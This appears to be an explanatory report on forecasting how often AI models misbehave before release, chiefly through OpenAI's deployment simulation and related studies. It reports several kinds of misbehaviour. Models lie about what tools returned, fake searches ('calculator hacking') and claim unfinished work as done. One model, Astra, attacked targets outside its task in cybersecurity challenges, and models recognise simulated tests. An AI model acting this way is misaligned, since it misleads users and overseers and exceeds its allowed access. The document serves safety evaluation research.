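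Suppose a developer tests an agent one step at a time on records of successful work, and finds that it makes a harmful choice in 0.01% of steps. This implies a risk of about 1% over a 100-step task. But suppose the agent also has a 1% chance at each step of doing something harmless that never occurs in the records, such as starting to rewrite a program it was meant to repair. After that, its situation is unfamiliar, and the chance of a harmful choice rises to 5% per step. The agent will reach unfamiliar situations in 63% of tasks, and the overall risk of a harmful choice is about 55% per task.

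*When the Chain of Thought Knows Better* reports that a model can adopt an unsafe position early in a long dialogue and defend it until the end. Its refusal rate in the final turn can still look the same as that of a reliably safe model, so a test that scores only the last answer would miss the unsafe behaviour.

Letting the agent complete whole tasks solves part of the problem, because the agent then reaches the situations its own choices lead to. The tools and people in the test must still react as real ones would, including to mistakes that no tester anticipated. Each task also yields only one independent observation of whether the agent caused harm, and may take hours. Reusing transcripts from an earlier model would not help much, because the importance weights used to correct for differences between the two models become unreliable over long tasks.

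### Ways to predict beyond the tests

Without any new theory, a developer can reduce w, the share of deployment under untested conditions, by limiting the tools an agent may use or by sending unfamiliar requests to a person. Under the formula, this is guaranteed to help, provided that something can recognise an unfamiliar request. It would not work if untested conditions differed from tested ones only in a feature as inconspicuous as the date.

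Testing under more varied conditions also helps, in a sense that the theorem of Bellot and colleagues makes precise. Knowing the training data can help testers choose those conditions, as it did for the fish recipes and the insecure code.

Examining a model's internals may also help, since models that agree on every test but behave differently elsewhere must have different weights. The evidence is mixed so far. Under a distribution shift, the causal features used by Huang and colleagues remained more predictive than other features, but many deception probes failed when the kind of deception changed.

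A more ambitious proposal, developmental cognitive interpretability, is to explain an AI's behaviour by its motives and to model how those motives form during training. Researchers could then use the training history to predict behaviour in untested situations. Brown and Young (2026) tried this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using 298 small agents that learned to reach an object in a maze. Some agents trained on only one goal, such as a red cross, and others went on to train on a second, such as a red diamond. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which one it reached first.

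Their method gives each colour and shape a value and simulates how training changes these values. An object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and the agent tends to choose the object with the higher value. As a simplified example, suppose all values start at zero, all features count equally, and training on an object continues until its value reaches 4:

1. Training on a red cross raises "red" to 2 and "cross" to 2.
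2. A red diamond now has a value of 2, all of it from "red". Training on it adds the missing 2 in equal parts, so "red" rises to 3 and "diamond" to 1.
3. The agent then meets a blue cross, with a value of 2, and a blue diamond, with a value of 1. The predicted chance that it prefers the cross is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%.

The agent should therefore prefer crosses even though it trained on diamonds more recently. This prediction rests on two effects that Brown and Young observed in their agents. Values from the first stage of training persisted, and the agents came to value the second goal's new feature less when the two goals also shared a feature.

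The full method also estimates how strongly each feature attracts the agents and which features they confuse. It uses 57 adjustable numbers for all the agents together, while each agent has 4.8 million weights. It predicted the choices of agents left out of the fitting better than several simpler methods did. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also worked for agents with two, which is good evidence that it had captured something general about how these agents learn. Reversing the order of the stages can change an agent's preferences considerably, but a version that ignored the order did almost as well, so the method probably does not yet handle order properly.

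Brown and Young's agents all had the same type of network and training algorithm, and solved the same kind of maze. Brown and Young did not test language models, for which simple sums of values may not be enough. For example, a model that is misaligned only when it formats its answer as Python has a motive that depends on context, which a single fixed value for each feature can't represent. Brown and Young also tried giving pairs of features their own values, but this version predicted the maze agents less well. The closest evidence for language models comes from Chen and colleagues' persona vectors, which forecast the general level of a trait but not which untested prompts bring it out.

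## Forecasts checked against deployed models

When a company releases a new model, it can't know exactly which prompts users will send, but it often has records of what they sent to the previous one. In June 2026 OpenAI announced deployment simulation, a method that uses these records to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared such forecasts with real traffic after release, whereas Jones and colleagues could check theirs only against simulated deployments.

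### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method works as follows:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Let the new model write the next answer.
3. Search these answers automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix a grader for each kind of misbehaviour and count the answers it flags. The share flagged is the forecast.
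5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare.

If x is a conversation up to the user's latest message, the forecast estimates

Σ D_old(x) · e_new(x),

whereas the true behaviour rate after release is

Σ D_new(x) · e_new(x).

The new model's elicitation probabilities appear in both sums, so the method doesn't have to assume that the two models behave alike. The forecast can still be wrong if conversations change after the release, or if the new model's elicitation probabilities in the simulation differ from those in real use.

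This prediction comes before deployment, but only after the developer has had the new model write many answers and counted the bad ones.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material, and most of the others involve deception, such as lying about what a tool returned. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers. The data exclude business customers, software that calls the models directly, conversations with file attachments, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The results therefore apply mainly to ordinary use of ChatGPT.

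### Predicting whether a behaviour will become more common

OpenAI's usual safety tests include "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Comparing how often the new and old models fail on them can be used to predict whether the failure rate in deployment will rise or fall. Williams and colleagues compared this method with the simulation on nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases, giving 27 changes in the failure rate to predict. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and the challenging prompts in 7.

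The two scores make the evidence for this advantage look stronger than it is. The methods disagreed on only five of the 13 changes, and the simulation was right each time. If both methods were equally good, there would be a 3% chance that all five disagreements favoured the simulation. Three of the five concerned extremism, where the challenging prompts drew no failures from any of the models, so the method using them predicted no change and was marked wrong.

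A developer also can't tell before release which changes will be large. Over all 27 changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the challenging prompts 16 times. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times. The summary of The Decoder's article *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the simulation's accuracy as 92% but omits that this figure covers only large changes.

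### Predicting how common it will be

These are some of the rates for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 answers:

| Behaviour | Rate with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
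| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

One of the best forecasts was for lying about tools, which became three times as common. The simulation predicted its new rate to within about 4%. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was 21 times too low.

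OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports 60 forecasts for three models. The predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

A high correlation is easy to achieve here because some behaviours are far more common than others in every model. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts about 70 times as often as it produced extremist content, and almost any sensible forecast would put the first well above the second. Across the 20 behaviours of GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that assumes each rate stays the same as in GPT-5.2. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

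Williams and colleagues had planned a formal test of whether the simulation does better than assuming unchanged rates. If a forecast gives a behaviour the probability p, and the behaviour then occurs in K of N real answers, its penalty is

−(K · ln p + (N − K) · ln(1 − p))/N.

A forecast receives a lower penalty when it assigned the observed count a higher probability. The simulation had the lower penalty for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average penalty was slightly higher. If neither method had an advantage, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about 66% of the time (p = 0.66). The test therefore does not support the claim that the simulation is more accurate overall.

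It doesn't show that the simulation is useless either, because a few common behaviours largely determined the result. The simulation's gain on lying about tools almost exactly cancelled its loss on fabricated facts, so a further loss on calculator hacking left it worse overall.

Williams and colleagues emphasise that the simulation did better when rates changed a lot. It was closer than the unchanged-rate assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Focusing on the behaviours that changed most favours the simulation, because the error of the unchanged-rate assumption is the size of the change.

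Nine of the 20 forecasts were wrong by a factor of more than 1.5. All nine were too low, so a developer who relied on them would have expected the model to be safer than it was in deployment.

### When the forecasts were fixed

Researchers can register forecasts publicly in advance to prevent later adjustments to fit the results. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, which they say was before its release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, which the main analysis uses. They say nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the following day.

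The table shows the p-values for each version of the analysis, where a lower value is stronger evidence for the simulation:

| Version | Against unchanged rates | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting errors | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The last row uses the April forecasts but corrects two mistakes. A copying error had given GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the unchanged-rate assumption look worse than it was. The other mistake had weakened the forecasts based on challenging prompts. Williams and colleagues found both mistakes after seeing the results, so they say the value of 0.047 should not count as confirmation. The forecasts made before release did not significantly outperform either alternative.

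### Changed conversations or an unfaithful copy

After release, simulating GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations shows how much of an error comes from changes in the conversations and how much from the simulation itself. Any difference between the simulated rate and the real rate must come from the simulation, apart from chance.

For example, suppose the forecast from old conversations is 10 per 100,000, the simulation on new conversations gives 12, and the real rate is 40. The change in conversations accounts for a factor of 12/10 = 1.2, and the unfaithful simulation for a factor of 40/12 ≈ 3.3. Multiplied together, they give the full error, a factor of 4. The two errors can also cancel, so a forecast may be accurate by luck.

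For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mostly from the simulation. If the simulation had been perfectly faithful, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated answers and the software that serves users. They have since fixed this, but only forecasts for later models can show how much the fix helps.

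A developer can look for such problems before a release by simulating the model already in use and comparing the simulated rates of its behaviours with the known rates. If the simulated rate of some behaviour is only half the real rate, the forecast for the next model is suspect too.

Changes in conversations mattered less in this test, but it covered only successive models released a few months apart. Williams and colleagues warn that it does not show the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. Rates also varied while a single model was in use, typically by more from week to week than from one model to the next, although some of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions. Using only the most recent conversations might therefore improve the forecasts.

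Comparing forecasts with real traffic doesn't reveal the grader's errors, because the same grader produces both rates. For example, a grader might wrongly flag 10 harmless answers in every 100,000. If the forecast without those errors is 1 per 100,000 and the true rate is 5, the measured rates are 11 and 15. A forecast that is too low by a factor of 5 then appears too low by a factor of only about 1.4.

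### New and rare misbehaviour

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, before anyone had thought to measure it. Williams and colleagues later ran their automatic search on a simulation of that model's release and found that it would have revealed the problem in time. The result is encouraging, but it concerns only one behaviour, which was relatively common.

The forecast for GPT-5.4 was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of answers, or one in 35,000. A search of about 700,000 real conversations found none. This supports the forecast if the search finds every behaviour that appears at least ten times. A behaviour occurring at the forecast limit would appear 20 times on average in a sample of that size, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were ten such behaviours, the chance that any of them appeared fewer than ten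 times would be at most 5%.

A rate of 0.003% means about 30,000 cases in a billion answers, which is low for a minor fault but not for a serious one. For behaviours that already have a grader, OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure rates below one in 200,000 messages. As with any plain sampling, much rarer failures will usually not appear in the sample.

Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations likely to cause failures and then correcting for the oversampling, as in importance sampling. Extreme-value forecasts could also extend the results to rarer failures. Neither method would help if a new ability causes failures that old conversations never trigger.

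### Whether the model recognises the simulation

Because the prompts come from real users, a simulation should give the model fewer signs that it is in a test, which could otherwise distort the measured rates. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify each conversation as real or a test, and they searched the original model's reasoning for signs of awareness. The last column shows tests designed to provoke scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of a model's own aims:

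| Sign of awareness | Real use | Simulation | Scheming tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy classifies the conversation as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% |
| Reasoning considers grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% |

The simulation resembled real use much more closely than the scheming tests did. But GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations, whereas in a forecast the new model continues another model's. A capable model might notice that the earlier answers don't sound like its own.

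### Agents with simulated tools

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each reply can depend on files or websites that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to the real systems would also risk the very damage the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model play the part of the tools. They gave it four kinds of help:

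- the original conversation, including what the real tools had returned;
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands;
- a database of tool calls and replies from other conversations;
- read-only access to network services.

Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to coding agents. A judge based on GPT-5.4 compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. Without the extra help, the judge picked the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of help, it picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They had repeatedly improved the simulator against this type of judge, so a different judge might still distinguish the two.

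When the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own tasks, the simulated rates of misbehaviour were similar to the real rates. They also predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more often than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the paper does not compare this prediction with GPT-5.5's later behaviour.

OpenAI has since used the method in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated rates of disallowed content by replaying recent conversations with GPT-5.4, and cautioned that user traffic changes over time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra's answers received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same tasks. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Astra's predicted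 rate is 0.063%, with a 95% interval from about 0.04% to 0.09%. The card's section on the simulation does not compare this rate with Astra's behaviour after release, and OpenAI describes the result mainly as a signal about risks inside the company.

The Astra simulation also seems to have been easier to recognise as a test than Sol's. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of simulated tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original records. Those records came from several models, so part of the gap between simulated and original tasks may reflect differences between models rather than flaws in the simulation. In the tasks where neither model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. A judge comparing real and simulated continuations picked the real one 57.4% of the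 time.

Another test in the same card shows what a simulation of ordinary work can miss. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not say whether Astra was allowed to use the internet, it attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs (12%). This rate and the 0.063% forecast are for different input distributions, so both can be correct if such situations are very rare among employees' coding tasks. Astra may also have behaved differently in the challenges because it often suspected that they were simulated.

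### Checks with public conversations

Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's main comparison, because the conversations are private. Williams and colleagues therefore tried the method with 100,000 conversations that people had with older models in 2023 and 2024, taken from WildChat, the public collection that Schwarzer and Niekum also used. For three GPT-5-series models, these forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of some behaviour 63.9% of the time, which is better than guessing, but not by enough to settle a close comparison.

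*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 behaviours. The correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. Prompts from WildChat also brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, although none of the original conversations contained answers from that model, which shows that public prompts can bring out a fault specific to a new model.

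The method did much worse on six behaviours that are most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished work, with errors about 37 times as large as those for the other behaviours. Most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tools, so they give a model few opportunities to misbehave in these ways. Outside evaluators usually can't read a model's full reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviours rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but forecasts for concealed uncertainty became about three times less accurate.

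This replication still comes from OpenAI's own researchers, who checked the forecasts against the company's private data. Sheahan and Carroll had no real rates for other companies' models, so they replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 to judge which answers were misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates test conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. For those models, the WildChat and Petri rankings agreed on the order of 53 of 55 pairs.

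Such close agreement is surprising, since one method uses everyday prompts and the other artificial high-risk scenarios. The WildChat results may reflect a general tendency that also affects behaviour in dangerous situations. Alternatively, Petri's overall scores may depend mostly on common faults, such as inventing facts or following instructions poorly. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. Comparing the WildChat results with Petri's scores for individual behaviours, such as deception or resisting oversight, would help to find out.
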